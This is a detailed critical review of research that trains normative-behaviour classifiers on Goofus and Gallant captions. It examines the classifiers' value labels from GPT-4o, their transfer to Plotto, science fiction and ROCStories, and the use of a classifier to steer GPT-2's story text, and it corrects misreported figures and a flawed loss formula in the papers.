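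Putting one half of a strip in the training set and the other in the test set doesn't necessarily inflate the score. The halves have opposite labels, so a model that had only memorised that phone messages are bad would mislabel Gallant's caption. But a model trained on Goofus's half would already have seen the situation, and might only need to detect what had changed. Repeated lessons are more likely to inflate the score, because a magazine that has taught children to clean up after themselves for decades has probably printed similar captions with the same label. Keeping whole strips together and removing near-duplicates would deal with both problems. Training on strips up to 2010 and testing on later ones would be a harder test, and closer to what a prior has to do.

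## Labelling the principle behind each act

An agent can't do much with a verdict of only "normative" or "non-normative". If a classifier labels a household robot's plan to vacuum at six in the morning "non-normative", the robot can't tell whether to wait, work more quietly or ask first. The people who maintain the robot also have trouble with wrong verdicts, which, as Al Nahian and colleagues pointed out in 2022, are hard to explain or correct if the system has no representation of the principle at stake. *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, a set of slides from 2024 about the same project, lists the issue as "Black and White Morality".

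The 2025 release therefore adds principles, such as "be responsible", to the 819 captions that have drawings. Each caption gets two principles, with the more representative one first, and keeps its existing label for whether the act follows or breaks a norm.

### From free text to a fixed list

In their first attempt, in 2022, the researchers let crowd workers name the principles in their own words, then sorted the answers into 13 groups and trained models to predict the group. The best model got 50 of 155 test panels right (32%), while always answering "friendliness" would have got 27 right. People did worse, with a reported accuracy of 13.9%, although the paper's figures for the 13 principles average 16.3%. Participants judged only one panel per principle, so a few odd panels could have lowered their score a lot. None of the 25 people who judged the cleanliness panel, for example, put cleanliness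 first.

For the 2025 release, Al Nahian and colleagues decided that free text was too varied to learn from and used an existing list of values instead. The list comes from *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022), which compiled 54 values from four established social science surveys. Some are ways of behaving ("be polite") and others are states worth having ("have a comfortable life"). To identify the values behind arguments on public controversies, Kiesel and colleagues' annotators imagined asking the arguer "Why is that good?" and decided whether the reply might be, for example, "Because it is good to be polite".

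To shorten the list, Al Nahian and colleagues ran Kiesel and colleagues' trained model on the captions, which left 27 values. This is a weak filter. On arguments about unfamiliar topics, the best model Kiesel and colleagues trained had an average recall of 0.19, so for a typical value it missed about four cases in five. A model that never detected any value would have matched its 92% accuracy, because the average value applied to only 8% of the arguments.

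The model had also learned from arguments about subjects such as austerity, where children's manners seldom come up. "Be neat and tidy" applied to 0.2% of the American arguments, or about ten of them, whereas cleanliness accounted for 11% of the strip's panels in the 2022 annotation. The filter could easily have dropped a value that the strip often teaches. The 2025 paper doesn't list the 27 values that the filter kept, so readers can't check whether this happened.

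### What the crowd disagreed about

Al Nahian and colleagues first gave the list to 150 crowd workers. Each worker saw eight captions with their drawings and chose the three principles that best represented each one. This produced three sets of answers for each of 400 captions, and the principle chosen most often became the caption's label.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

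κ = (P_observed − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

P_observed is the share of pairs of annotators who agree. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The crowd's kappa was 0.54. If chance alone would make 10% of pairs agree, then about 59% did (0.10 + 0.54 × 0.90). The standard formula assumes one choice per annotator, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers adapted it to three choices.

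Al Nahian and colleagues considered this agreement too low because it left the labels scattered over many principles, but it is normal for the task. Kiesel and colleagues' annotators reached 0.49 on a similar scale. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026, *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*) gave annotators of short Russian texts a guide with definitions and only ten values to choose from, and agreement still reached only 0.58. Al Nahian and colleagues explain that principles mean different things to different people and that one act can fit several. If so, some of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the captions, which a more consistent annotator would hide without resolving.

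### GPT-4o as annotator

They chose GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, as the more consistent annotator. They sent it only text, so crowd workers first described each drawing in plain sentences. Workers could write "The boy is frowning" but not "The boy is sad". A second worker checked each description and added anything missing. In one description, a boy on crutches is at a salad bar while another boy, smiling, puts salad on his plate.

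GPT-4o then received the scene description, the caption, a note of whether the act followed or violated a norm, and the list of principles with definitions. It had to name at least two principles, explain each choice, and suggest a new principle if none on the list fitted. The researchers repeated the query five times per caption and kept the most frequent answers, breaking ties for first place at random.

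The table shows one act going through these steps. The act comes from the 2025 paper, which gives "be responsible" and "be compliant" as principles the act fits. The scene and the five sets of answers are hypothetical.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Scene description | A boy is sitting at a desk. There is an open book on the desk. The television is off. |
| Action | Gallant does his studying before watching TV. |
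| Norm | Followed |
| Five answers for the first principle | Be responsible (3), be self-disciplined (1), be compliant (1) |
| Five answers for the second principle | Be compliant (3), be responsible (2) |
| Final labels | 1. Be responsible. 2. Be compliant. |

The explanations are more informative than the labels. In one example from the slides, Goofus makes a remark about a boy called A.J., who has company. According to GPT-4o's explanation, the remark implies that having company shouldn't stop A.J. from playing, which is inconsiderate and breaks the norm of being polite. A developer could read this explanation and decide whether it made sense.

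However, the prompt already includes the verdict on whether the act was wrong. This leaves that judgment to the strip's editors, but GPT-4o then has to justify whatever verdict it receives. If the prompt labels "I'm bored" as a violation, GPT-4o will probably find a norm that the remark violates. Repeating the query doesn't fix this. Al Nahian and colleagues treat a repeated answer as a sign of confidence, but a model that consistently misreads a caption will give the same wrong answer five times.

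The single compliance note is also too coarse for mixed cases such as the apology for the broken camera, because it can only mark honesty and care with other people's things as both followed or both violated.

### How much the human checks prove

Al Nahian and colleagues then showed GPT-4o's two principles to human reviewers, who could accept one, both or neither. In a pilot on 50 captions, the reviewers accepted at least one principle 91% of the time. In a random sample of 100 from the extended dataset, they accepted at least one 93% of the time and both 61% of the time.

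If these are shares of captions, reviewers accepted exactly one principle for 32 of the 100 and neither for seven. They therefore accepted 154 of the 200 individual labels (2 × 61 + 32) and rejected 23%. The paper doesn't report which principle they accepted when they accepted only one, so the acceptance rate for the first principle, which matters most for the results below, could be anywhere from 61% to 93%. The two rounds covered at most 150 captions, less than 20% of the dataset.

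Reviewers also tend to accept what a model suggests. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. The majority view overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's labels when people worked unaided, and with 81% to 87% when they could see GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Those people could choose any theme on the list, whereas the strip's reviewers could only accept or reject what GPT-4o suggested.

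There is also evidence that people labelling texts independently often agree with a model's labels. Chetvergov and colleagues asked two people to label each of 1,000 texts without showing them the label that two language models had agreed on. At least one person chose the models' value for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%. The selection of texts favoured agreement, though, because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring ones on which the models agreed. GPT-4o, by contrast, had to label every caption, including the obscure ones.

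Al Nahian and colleagues already had the data for a better check. In the first crowd round, people who had never seen GPT-4o's answers labelled 400 captions using the same 27 principles. Comparing their labels with GPT-4o's would show how often its first choice matched the crowd's, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

### What the classifier learned

Al Nahian and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on GPT-4o's labels and scored it on a strict and a relaxed measure. A prediction is correct on the strict measure only if it matches the first principle, while matching either principle is enough on the relaxed one. The counts below again assume 155 test captions.

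| Input | Measure | Correct out of 155 | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Strict | 82 | 52.9% | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Caption and scene | Strict | 81 | 52.3% | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Caption | Relaxed | 116 | 74.8% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Caption and scene | Relaxed | 116 | 74.8% | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The researchers conclude that the model does better without the scene descriptions, and suggest that the extra text overwhelms it. Without the descriptions, the model labels one more caption correctly on the strict measure and the same number on the relaxed measure. The F1 scores differ by two or three points, but a single caption with a rare principle could account for most of that. The results are not good evidence that the descriptions either help or hurt.

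Relaxing the measure turned 34 of the 73 strict errors into correct answers. Some of this improvement is automatic, since it is easier to match one of two acceptable answers than a single one. But it also fits what Chetvergov and colleagues found when they let language models rank three values. The models put the reference value first 68% of the time and in the top three 89% of the time, and half of their wrong first choices were values that psychologists consider closely related to it. Confusing "be responsible" with "be compliant" is a much smaller mistake than confusing it with "have a comfortable life".

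The F1 scores are far below the accuracy because of how the researchers averaged them. If they had weighted each principle by how often it occurs, average recall would equal accuracy, but the strict recall is only 0.20. They must have taken a plain average of the scores for each principle, which gives a principle with two test captions as much weight as one with 40. For example, if the test set contained 20 principles and the classifier had an F1 of 0.64 on six common ones and zero on the other 14, the average would be 0.19, the same as the strict F1. The classifier has probably learned a few common principles reasonably well and most of the others hardly at all.

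The MCC gives a rough idea of how uneven the labels are. If the classifier predicts each principle about as often as it occurs, then MCC = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is the accuracy it would get if its answers were shuffled at random. An accuracy of 0.529 and an MCC of 0.37 imply that chance is about 0.25, compared with 0.04 if all 27 principles were equally common. Chance also equals the sum of the principles' squared shares, so the most common principle should cover between 25% and 50% of the test captions (0.5² = 0.25). Always choosing that principle would be right equally often, so an accuracy of 52.9% is less impressive than it seems for a choice among 27 principles.

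More captions would help with the rare principles, but probably not all of them equally. In the 2022 experiment, the text model correctly labelled seven of ten "caution" panels after training on 27 examples, but two of 21 "respect" panels after training on 85. Danger may be easier to recognise from the words than disrespect. Kiesel et al. (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 4*, report a similar pattern from a competition in which 39 teams predicted values from a set of more than 9,000 arguments. The best F1 was 0.87 for concern with nature and 0.39 for humility.

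The principle classifier also takes the compliance note as an input. In these experiments the note was always correct because it came from the strip, but an agent in a new setting would first have to get it from the two-way classifier. If that classifier misclassified a kindness as an offence, the principle classifier would then label the kindness with a norm it had supposedly broken.

### Whose reading of the strip

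GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the test labels. The 52.9% therefore measures how often BERT matches GPT-4o's first choice, and a perfect score would mean only that BERT had reproduced GPT-4o's labels, including its mistakes. Al Nahian and colleagues proposed the strip as a way to avoid the biases of online text, but the label for the principle behind each act now comes from GPT-4o, which was trained on a great deal of that text. The strip's editors still determine which boy is right.

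Such a reading can be plausible but still biased. The models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested mislabelled 30% of texts about the welfare of everyone as care for people close by, but made the opposite mistake only 3% of the time. If GPT-4o has a similar bias, a classifier trained on its labels will learn it. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) found model-written labels a workable, cheap way to train small classifiers, but warned that this would magnify the labeller's biases. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that classifiers trained this way were less accurate and made unstable predictions, especially for complex tasks and rare classes. Labelling the strip's principles is a complex task with rare classes.

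Human labels also contain errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels in existing datasets were wrong, and found that language models annotated about as well as traditional methods or better. The strip's crowd labels, with a kappa of 0.54, were far from a reliable standard, so using GPT-4o to label the training captions is defensible. Using it to label the test captions is much harder to justify, because those labels are the standard for judging whether the classifier is correct. Collecting three independent human labels for each of the 155 test captions would take 465 judgements, fewer than half of the 1,200 collected in the first crowd round.

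## Transfer to other kinds of story

All the scores so far come from *Goofus and Gallant* captions, but a prior is only useful if it works on other text. Frazier and colleagues therefore tested their classifiers on two collections of fiction, first with no further training and then after training on some of the new material. Without further training, the best accuracy was 74.1% on one collection, which is no better than giving the same answer every time, and 73.1% on the other.

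### Two collections of fiction

*Plotto* is a manual for writers that William Wallace Cook published in 1928. It lists plot points that a writer can chain into a story. Each is a short description of an event, with slots for the characters. Cook's theory was that conflict arises when a purpose meets an obstacle, so the plot points mostly describe people who are in trouble or causing it.

Frazier and colleagues removed 562 of the book's 1,462 plot points (38%) because some were overtly racist or misogynistic, which left 900. This was reasonable, but the removed plot points are probably where the norms of 1928 and today differ most. The results therefore don't show whether a classifier trained on a gentle children's comic would recognise racism.

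The other collection consists of plot summaries that fans wrote for science fiction series and films, including *Babylon 5*, *Doctor Who*, *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. From 4,592 sentences, the researchers picked out by hand those in which a character does something, which left 800 events. They replaced common names such as Anakin with pronouns, as they had with Goofus and Gallant. Peng and colleagues, who used the same source a year later, give a typical sentence: "Lyta accuses Sinclair of attempting to murder the ambassador". Even a person would hesitate to judge this sentence, since the accusation may be brave or malicious, and Sinclair may or may not have attempted the murder.

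Some summaries described good and bad behaviour in one sentence, and the researchers split these sentences into separate events. This made the test easier, because Al Nahian and colleagues later found that their model had difficulty with mixed cases. A system using the classifier on its own would not have a person to split the sentences.

Peng and colleagues describe transfer to Plotto as medium and transfer to science fiction as far. Plotto's stories still take place on Earth, while the science fiction has aliens, spaceships and laser weapons, which never appear in the strip.

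### Labels by vote

Neither collection came with labels, so Frazier and colleagues paid five crowd workers in the United States per item to label it normative or non-normative. They asked the workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, as they had asked the human participants tested on the captions. For science fiction, the workers were to judge by the standards of the fictional universe.

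Surprise is an imperfect guide to norms. It can count against unusually good behaviour, as it may have done with some of Gallant's captions, and it can excuse bad behaviour that readers expect, such as a swindler in a crime plot swindling again. The classifier could therefore disagree with the raters because it had learned a slightly different concept. The science fiction instruction adds another difficulty. Destroying an enemy ship may be ordinary conduct in a war story, but the classifier receives only the sentence, without the context of the war.

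The experiments test whether the classifier still works when the genre changes. They don't show how well it would work with another society's norms, because the strip and the raters are both American.

Frazier and colleagues then kept a Plotto phrase only if at least four of the five raters agreed on it, and a science fiction sentence only if all five did.

| Collection | Before voting | Kept | Dropped |
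|---|---|---|---|
| Plotto | 900 | 555 | 345 (38%) |
| Science fiction | 800 | 445 | 355 (44%) |

With five votes and two labels, the dropped Plotto phrases must all have split the raters three to two. Random voting would have split 62.5% of the phrases that way, so the raters agreed more than chance would predict, but they still split three to two on more than a third of the phrases. The science fiction raters apparently found their task easier, since they were unanimous on 56% of the sentences, compared with about 6% expected from random voting.

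If a norm is what a group expects, an evenly divided group may have no norm for the classifier to get right, which is a decent argument for dropping disputed items. But the classifier will still label such items in use. If it labelled only half of the 345 dropped phrases correctly, an accuracy of 74.1% on the rest would come to about 65% on all 900.

### The published results

The table gives the scores of the two strongest models before (zero-shot) and after (few-shot) further training on the new collection.

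| Collection | Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Zero-shot MCC | Few-shot accuracy | Few-shot MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotto | BERT | 74.1% | 0.338 | 83.8% | 0.544 |
| Plotto | XLNet | 54.3% | 0.307 | 83.8% | 0.552 |
| Science fiction | BERT | 65.0% | 0.381 | 87.4% | 0.747 |
| Science fiction | XLNet | 73.1% | 0.427 | 83.9% | 0.658 |

Frazier and colleagues take the zero-shot results on Plotto as evidence that the strip alone gives "a strong prior" and that the model has not overfitted to the comic's situations and language. To judge this, we need to know how common each label was. The paper doesn't report that, but we can work it out from the other scores.

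### Recovering the baseline

Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and π the unknown share of normative items. The classifier misses a fraction 1 − R of the normative items, so false negatives make up π(1 − R) of the whole set. For each true positive there are 1/P − 1 false positives, which adds πR(1/P − 1). Together these are all the errors, or 1 − A. Solving for π gives:

π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)]

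For BERT's zero-shot result on Plotto, the paper reports A = 0.741, P = 0.494 and R = 0.535:

π = 0.259 / (0.465 + 0.535 × 1.024) = 0.259 / 1.013 ≈ 0.256

About 26% of the Plotto test phrases were therefore normative, so always answering "non-normative" would have been right about 74% of the time. The same calculation on the science fiction results gives 63% normative, so always answering "normative" would have been right 63% of the time. XLNet's scores give the same shares.

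The scores also fit exact counts for the two test sets. Plotto's test set appears to have had 278 phrases, about half of the 555, and 71 of them were normative. The science fiction test set had 223 sentences, about half of the 445, and 140 of them were normative. On these counts, BERT classified 206 Plotto phrases correctly without further training, one fewer than if it had labeled every phrase non-normative.

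After further training on Plotto, the DPCNN, the convolutional network from the earlier experiment, reached 74.8% accuracy. This was higher than BERT's zero-shot accuracy, but the DPCNN's MCC was only 0.103. All its published scores are consistent with it labelling one phrase normative, correctly, and the other 277 non-normative. That would give an accuracy of 208/278 = 74.8% and an MCC of 207 / √(1 × 71 × 207 × 277) = 0.103.

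A zero-shot classifier has no information about which label is more common, so it can't score well by always giving that label. Always answering "normative" would have scored 26%. BERT did distinguish between the two kinds of phrase to some extent. It labelled 54% of the normative ones normative (38 of 71), against 19% of the non-normative ones (39 of 207), a difference far too large to be chance. But the accuracy of 74.1% isn't evidence of this, because anyone who read twenty plot points would probably have noticed that most of them describe bad behaviour, and could have matched BERT by labelling every phrase non-normative.

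### How much of the skill survives

The next table gives the counts behind each result, calculated from the published scores. The last column averages the success rates on the two labels, which gives the expected accuracy if half the items had been normative. It can therefore be compared with BERT's 90.8% and XLNet's 84.6% on the strip, where the labels were almost evenly split.

| Collection | Model | Normative items correct | Non-normative items correct | Average rate |
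|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotto | BERT, zero-shot | 38 of 71 | 168 of 207 | 67% |
| Plotto | XLNet, zero-shot | 65 of 71 | 86 of 207 | 67% |
| Plotto | BERT, few-shot | 39 of 71 | 194 of 207 | 74% |
| Plotto | XLNet, few-shot | 42 of 71 | 191 of 207 | 76% |
| Science fiction | BERT, zero-shot | 74 of 140 | 71 of 83 | 69% |
| Science fiction | XLNet, zero-shot | 109 of 140 | 54 of 83 | 71% |
| Science fiction | BERT, few-shot | 119 of 140 | 76 of 83 | 88% |
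| Science fiction | XLNet, few-shot | 120 of 140 | 67 of 83 | 83% |

Guessing would average 50%. BERT scored about 41 points above that on the strip and 17 and 19 points above it on the new collections, so it kept a little less than half of its advantage over guessing. XLNet kept about half of its advantage on Plotto and 60% on science fiction, though its advantage on the strip was smaller than BERT's.

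Frazier and colleagues write that the zero-shot models did worse on science fiction than on Plotto. BERT's accuracy did fall, from 74.1% to 65.0%, but this was because the mix of labels was different. By MCC and by the average rate, both models did slightly better on science fiction. This doesn't show that science fiction is easier to judge than Plotto's melodrama. Only the science fiction labels were unanimous, so the two tests differ in how clear their cases are as well as in their subject.

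On Plotto, BERT and XLNet were about equally good at telling normative phrases from non-normative ones, but their accuracies differ by 20 points because XLNet labelled far too many phrases normative. It gave that label to 67% of them (186 of 278), while BERT gave it to 28%, close to the true 26%. This could not have been predicted from XLNet's results on the strip, where it slightly under-used the label, applying it to about 42% of the captions when the true share was 51%. A developer could correct this kind of over-labelling by raising the score required for a "normative" label, but choosing the new cut-off would take some labelled examples or at least a good estimate of the true share of normative phrases.

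The best zero-shot figures, 74.1% and 73.1%, also come from different models. A developer with no labels would have had to choose a model in advance, presumably BERT because it scored higher on the strip. BERT would have scored 65.0% on science fiction, which is only five more correct answers than labeling all 223 items "normative" would give.

### What the strip contributed

The two older designs barely transferred. The DPCNN had an MCC of 0.538 on the strip, but only 0.058 on Plotto and 0.052 on science fiction before further training. The BiLSTM's MCC fell from 0.417 on the strip to 0.146 on Plotto and 0.015 on science fiction. This fits the suspicion that the comic's captions contain wording that predicts the label but has little to do with norms.

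BERT and XLNet, trained on the same captions, kept a good part of their skill. Their advantage must come mainly from pretraining, which exposed them to vast amounts of ordinary text about theft, betrayal and murder. But without training on the strip, BERT's MCC was 0.103 on Plotto and −0.037 on science fiction, and XLNet's was 0.148 and 0.066. These are poor baselines because the output layer was presumably still random, but they show that pretraining alone doesn't make a usable classifier. It is likely that pretraining supplied most of the knowledge of good and bad conduct, and that training on the strip taught the models which distinction to make. Other clearly labelled examples might have taught this just as well, but Frazier and colleagues didn't try any.

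### What further training added

The few-shot results are much better and clearly beat the baseline on both collections. The models presumably trained on the halves that were not in the test sets, about 277 Plotto phrases and 222 science fiction sentences. Even these small sets required many human judgements. The researchers collected 4,500 (5 × 900) to get 555 usable Plotto labels, or about eight per label. The science fiction labels took nine each, after someone had picked out the sentences by hand.

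Almost all of BERT's improvement was on the more common label. On Plotto, the number of non-normative phrases it classified correctly rose from 168 to 194, while the number of normative ones rose only from 38 to 39. On science fiction, it classified 45 more normative sentences correctly and five more non-normative ones. BERT must have learned, in part, how common each label was in the new material. It can't have learned only that, because a model that just predicts "non-normative" more often will usually get fewer normative phrases right, and BERT didn't.

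With a small number of labels, BERT reached an MCC of 0.747 on science fiction and 0.544 on Plotto, against 0.818 on the strip. Frazier and colleagues say that these labels bring accuracy nearly to the level reached on the strip, which is fair for science fiction but not for Plotto, where BERT still misjudged 32 of the 71 normative phrases.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the strip helped at this stage, because every few-shot model was trained on the strip first. There was no BERT model trained only on the 277 Plotto phrases for comparison. Such a model might have done worse, but if it had done just as well, a few hundred labels from the new setting would be enough by themselves. The prior would then matter only where there are no labels, which is where it performed worst.

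### The everyday stories that defeated it

Peng and colleagues then tested the classifier on ROCStories, a collection of 52,666 five-sentence stories, often about ordinary events such as going for a jog or taking a test at school. They report that it "did not transfer well", although this looks like the most promising material of the three, since the strip also shows children in everyday settings such as school. They give no figure, so readers can't tell whether the classifier did slightly worse than on Plotto or no better than guessing.

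The researchers also collected their own labels for ROCStories and trained a BERT model on those alone, without the strip. It reached 94.6% on held-out sentences from the stories. In the same paper, classifiers trained on the strip and then trained further reached 89.7% on Plotto and 87.5% on science fiction. The paper doesn't give the mix of labels in these test sets, so the three figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the model trained without the strip had the highest score, which suggests that the strip is unnecessary once someone has labelled enough of the new material.

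Peng and colleagues don't explain why the classifier did worst on ROCStories, the most familiar setting, but elsewhere they describe its events as mundane and usually without strong connotations of normativity. The strip has no neutral examples, so a classifier trained on it has no good label for a woman tying her shoes before a run. Peng and colleagues later counted neutral sentences as normative when they had people judge generated sentences. If they used the same rule for the stories, a classifier that spread neutral events across both labels would make many mistakes.

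Suppose that 70 of 100 sentences are neutral, 20 describe good behaviour and 10 describe bad behaviour. A classifier that labels 90% of the good and bad behaviour correctly, but wrongly labels half of the neutral sentences non-normative, would get 27 + 35 = 62 sentences right. Always answering "normative" would get 90 right. The classifier judges conduct as well as BERT did on the strip, but it scores poorly because most of the sentences contain no conduct to judge.

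The other two collections would have hidden this weakness because they favour sentences in which someone clearly behaves well or badly. The researchers chose the science fiction sentences by hand for their events, and Plotto consists of conflicts. Raters also had to choose between two labels, so they may well have split over neutral items, which the vote then removed.

Missing context may be a second cause, since a sentence from the middle of a five-sentence story often depends on the ones before it. "She decided to keep it" describes theft if she has found a wallet, but kindness if she has found a stray kitten. A plot point from Plotto is more likely to make sense on its own, because writers have to be able to look it up and use it.

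If neutral events are the main problem, then resemblance to the comic strip doesn't reliably predict where the classifier will work. Al Nahian and colleagues rely on that resemblance in their 2021 paper on game-playing agents. They built one game world around a children's playground so that unfamiliar surroundings would not be an issue, and designed it so that an agent can finish using only neutral actions. But the ROCStories results suggest that the classifier handles neutral actions badly even in familiar places.

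Peng and colleagues suggest a classifier with a third label for neutral sentences, to make a text generator produce only normative sentences. The third label would also help with transfer to other kinds of story, but someone would have to find neutral examples outside the strip. The principles that Al Nahian and colleagues added in 2025 give more detail about each good or bad act, but they don't cover acts that are neither.

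### Misreported figures in the later papers

Later papers in the series overstate the zero-shot results. The 2021 paper states that Frazier and colleagues reported 83% and 85% on zero-shot transfer to two other collections. Those figures don't appear as zero-shot results in the 2019 preprint or the 2020 conference version. The two versions have matching tables, and the best zero-shot accuracies in both are 74.1% and 73.1%.

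The 83% looks like the few-shot accuracy on Plotto, 83.8%, with the decimal cut off. The 85% matches no accuracy in either version, but someone may have copied it from the wrong column, since BERT's few-shot recall on science fiction was 0.85. Both numbers are most likely mistakes, and both err in the same direction.

Peng and colleagues make a similar but vaguer claim. After reporting their classifiers' results on original and machine-generated sentences, they conclude that the classifier achieves good zero-shot transfer to more datasets. None of the classifiers in that comparison was zero-shot in the sense of being trained only on the strip and then tested on new stories. Two had further training on the new material, and the other three, including the one for ROCStories, had never trained on the strip.

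The 2021 error matters more because in that paper Al Nahian and colleagues trained the classifier only on the strip and then used it to judge actions in three games, which they call "effectively zero-shot transfer". A reader who trusts the 83% and 85% figures would expect the classifier to be wrong about one time in six. In the original zero-shot tests, BERT was wrong about one time in four on Plotto and one time in three on science fiction, on items chosen because people agreed about them.

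## Steering a language model with the classifier

Peng and colleagues first put a normative classifier to practical use in 2020, to change what GPT-2 writes. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on text from the internet, so its output includes some of the bad behaviour that people describe there. The researchers wanted GPT-2 to describe such behaviour less often without making its English worse. The work predates ChatGPT by two years, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

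Human raters found fewer non-normative sentences in all three kinds of story after the language model's training. But each classifier had been trained on labelled examples of the kind of story it classified, so the results don't show that a classifier trained only on the comic strip can steer a language model.

### One round of training

The experiments used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, about as many as the smaller BERT. One round of training has four steps:

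1. GPT-2 receives a sentence from a story and writes a continuation.
2. The classifier labels the continuation 1 (normative) or 0 (non-normative).
3. A formula turns a label of 0 into a penalty and adds it to GPT-2's loss.
4. The training procedure adjusts GPT-2's weights in response to the loss.

Peng and colleagues call this a policy-gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score and changes to score better. The "policy" is GPT-2's way of choosing the next word, and the method should make high-scoring sentences more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

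### What the printed formula does

For a sentence s of n words, the ordinary loss is the average of the losses on the individual words:

L(s) = −(1/n) × [ln P(word 1) + … + ln P(word n)]

P is the probability that GPT-2 gives each word after the ones before it. The method adds a penalty, u(s):

total loss = L(s) + u(s), where u(s) = ρβ(1 − C(s)) × L(s)

C(s) is the classifier's label. The product of the multipliers ρ and β sets the strength of the penalty. A normative sentence has C(s) = 1, so its penalty is zero.

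Suppose GPT-2 writes "He robbed her" and assigns the three words probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The word losses are 0.92, 1.61 and 2.30, so their mean, L(s), is 1.61. If ρ is 4 and β is 1 (invented values), the penalty is 4 × 1.61 = 6.44 and the total loss is 8.05. A normative sentence with the same word probabilities would have a total loss of 1.61.

This would make GPT-2 more likely to write "He robbed her", not less, because ordinary training by gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the loss. The sentence's label stays at 0 whatever happens to the weights, so the total loss can fall only if L(s) falls, which requires the three words to become more probable. If an update raised their probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total loss would fall from 8.05 to 5.84, and GPT-2 would be almost four times as likely to write the sentence (0.03 against 0.008).

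The same is true for any positive ρ and β, because the total loss is just the ordinary loss times a constant:

total loss = [1 + ρβ(1 − C(s))] × L(s)

Gradient descent on this formula would reinforce everything GPT-2 writes, and would reinforce the non-normative sentences most.

A standard policy gradient works differently. Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018), in *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, used one to steer plots towards a chosen event, such as a marriage. Riedl and Harrison were among the co-authors. Their update multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction of change that makes the output more likely:

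change in weights ∝ R × ∇ ln P(output)

A large positive reward R makes the output much more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The next table compares this with the printed formula, using the invented values above and rewards of +1 and −1.

| Sentence | C(s) | Push towards the sentence, printed formula | Push towards the sentence, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | 1 | 1 | +1 |
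| Non-normative | 0 | 5 | −1 |

### What the update may have been

The verbal description of the update doesn't match the formula either. In the description, the loss is "added to each logit" of the generated text before training adjusts the weights. At each position, GPT-2 has one logit for every word in its vocabulary. Adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

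If the number were applied only to the word that GPT-2 had chosen, that word would look more probable than it was. Training does little to reinforce a word that already looks almost certain, so non-normative sentences, which have the larger losses, would get less reinforcement than normative ones. This would favour normative text, as intended, but this interpretation of the ambiguous phrase is a guess.

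The paper doesn't link to any code that would settle the question, and a later paper by the same first author doesn't settle it either. *XFBoost* (Peng and Sollami, 2022) uses the technique to improve descriptions of clothes for online shops. It reprints the formula without β, repeats the phrase about logits, and gives the labels in two opposite ways. In the explanation of the formula, 0 marks a description that people don't want, but in the examples of labelled descriptions, 0 marks one that people prefer. With the second labelling, the extra weight would fall on the preferred descriptions, which is correct for gradient descent.

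Peng and Sollami also define the target words in the loss as the "ground truth", which usually means text written by people. If the 2020 method measured its loss against the human-written continuation, GPT-2 would be trained more strongly on the human author's text whenever its own continuation was non-normative. That could work for everyday stories, but it would be an odd way to improve continuations of Plotto, where most of the human-written phrases are non-normative.

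Human raters found less non-normative text after the 2020 training, and they found the clothing descriptions significantly more accurate after the 2022 training. These results suggest that the code didn't follow the printed formula, which should have the opposite effect if implemented literally. The experiments are evidence that some form of penalty from a classifier worked, but readers can't tell exactly which form.

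### What human raters found

For Plotto and science fiction, Peng and colleagues steered GPT-2 with the classifiers that had been trained on the comic strip and then further trained on each collection. For ROCStories, they used the classifier trained without the strip.

The table gives the share of GPT-2's sentences that people rated non-normative. The last column gives a rough 95% range for the drop in that share, assuming that people rated the stated number of sentences from each version of GPT-2 and that the ratings were independent.

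| Stories | Classifier's training | Sentences | Before | After | Fall in points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | ROCStories labels only | 50 | 58% | 23% | 35 | 17 to 53 |
| Plotto | Strip, then Plotto labels | 50 | 73% | 53% | 20 | 1 to 39 |
| Science fiction | Strip, then science fiction labels | 300 | 27% | 18% | 9 | 2 to 16 |

The sample sizes are approximate, because the published percentages fit totals of about 53, 48 or 49, and 301 slightly better. The relative decreases are about 60%, 27% and 33%, consistent with the 27% to 61% in the paper's abstract.

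The ROCStories result is far too large to be due to chance. The Plotto result is much less certain, because with only 50 sentences the true fall could be close to zero. Even if the fall was 20 points, more than half of the output was still non-normative.

The largest fall came with the ROCStories classifier, the only one never trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, so the paper's most impressive figure is not evidence of the comic's effect. It doesn't prove that the comic was a hindrance either, because the stories differed as well as the classifiers, and the ROCStories classifier was also the most accurate on human-written sentences.

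The starting rates partly reflect the source material. Before the training, 73% of GPT-2's Plotto continuations were non-normative, close to the rate of about 74% among the Plotto phrases that Frazier and colleagues kept. The 58% rate for ROCStories is harder to explain. The stories are mundane and raters were told to count neutral sentences as normative, so one would expect a rate well below that of science fiction. The opening sentences in the test may have been unusually dark. If so, the 35-point fall might not hold for ordinary openings.

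Counting neutral sentences as normative also affects what the improvement means. GPT-2 could lower its rate of non-normative sentences by writing that a character returns a lost wallet or that he looks out of the window. That is fine for many purposes, since the developer wanted harmless sentences, but a lower rate isn't evidence that GPT-2 learned to describe good conduct.

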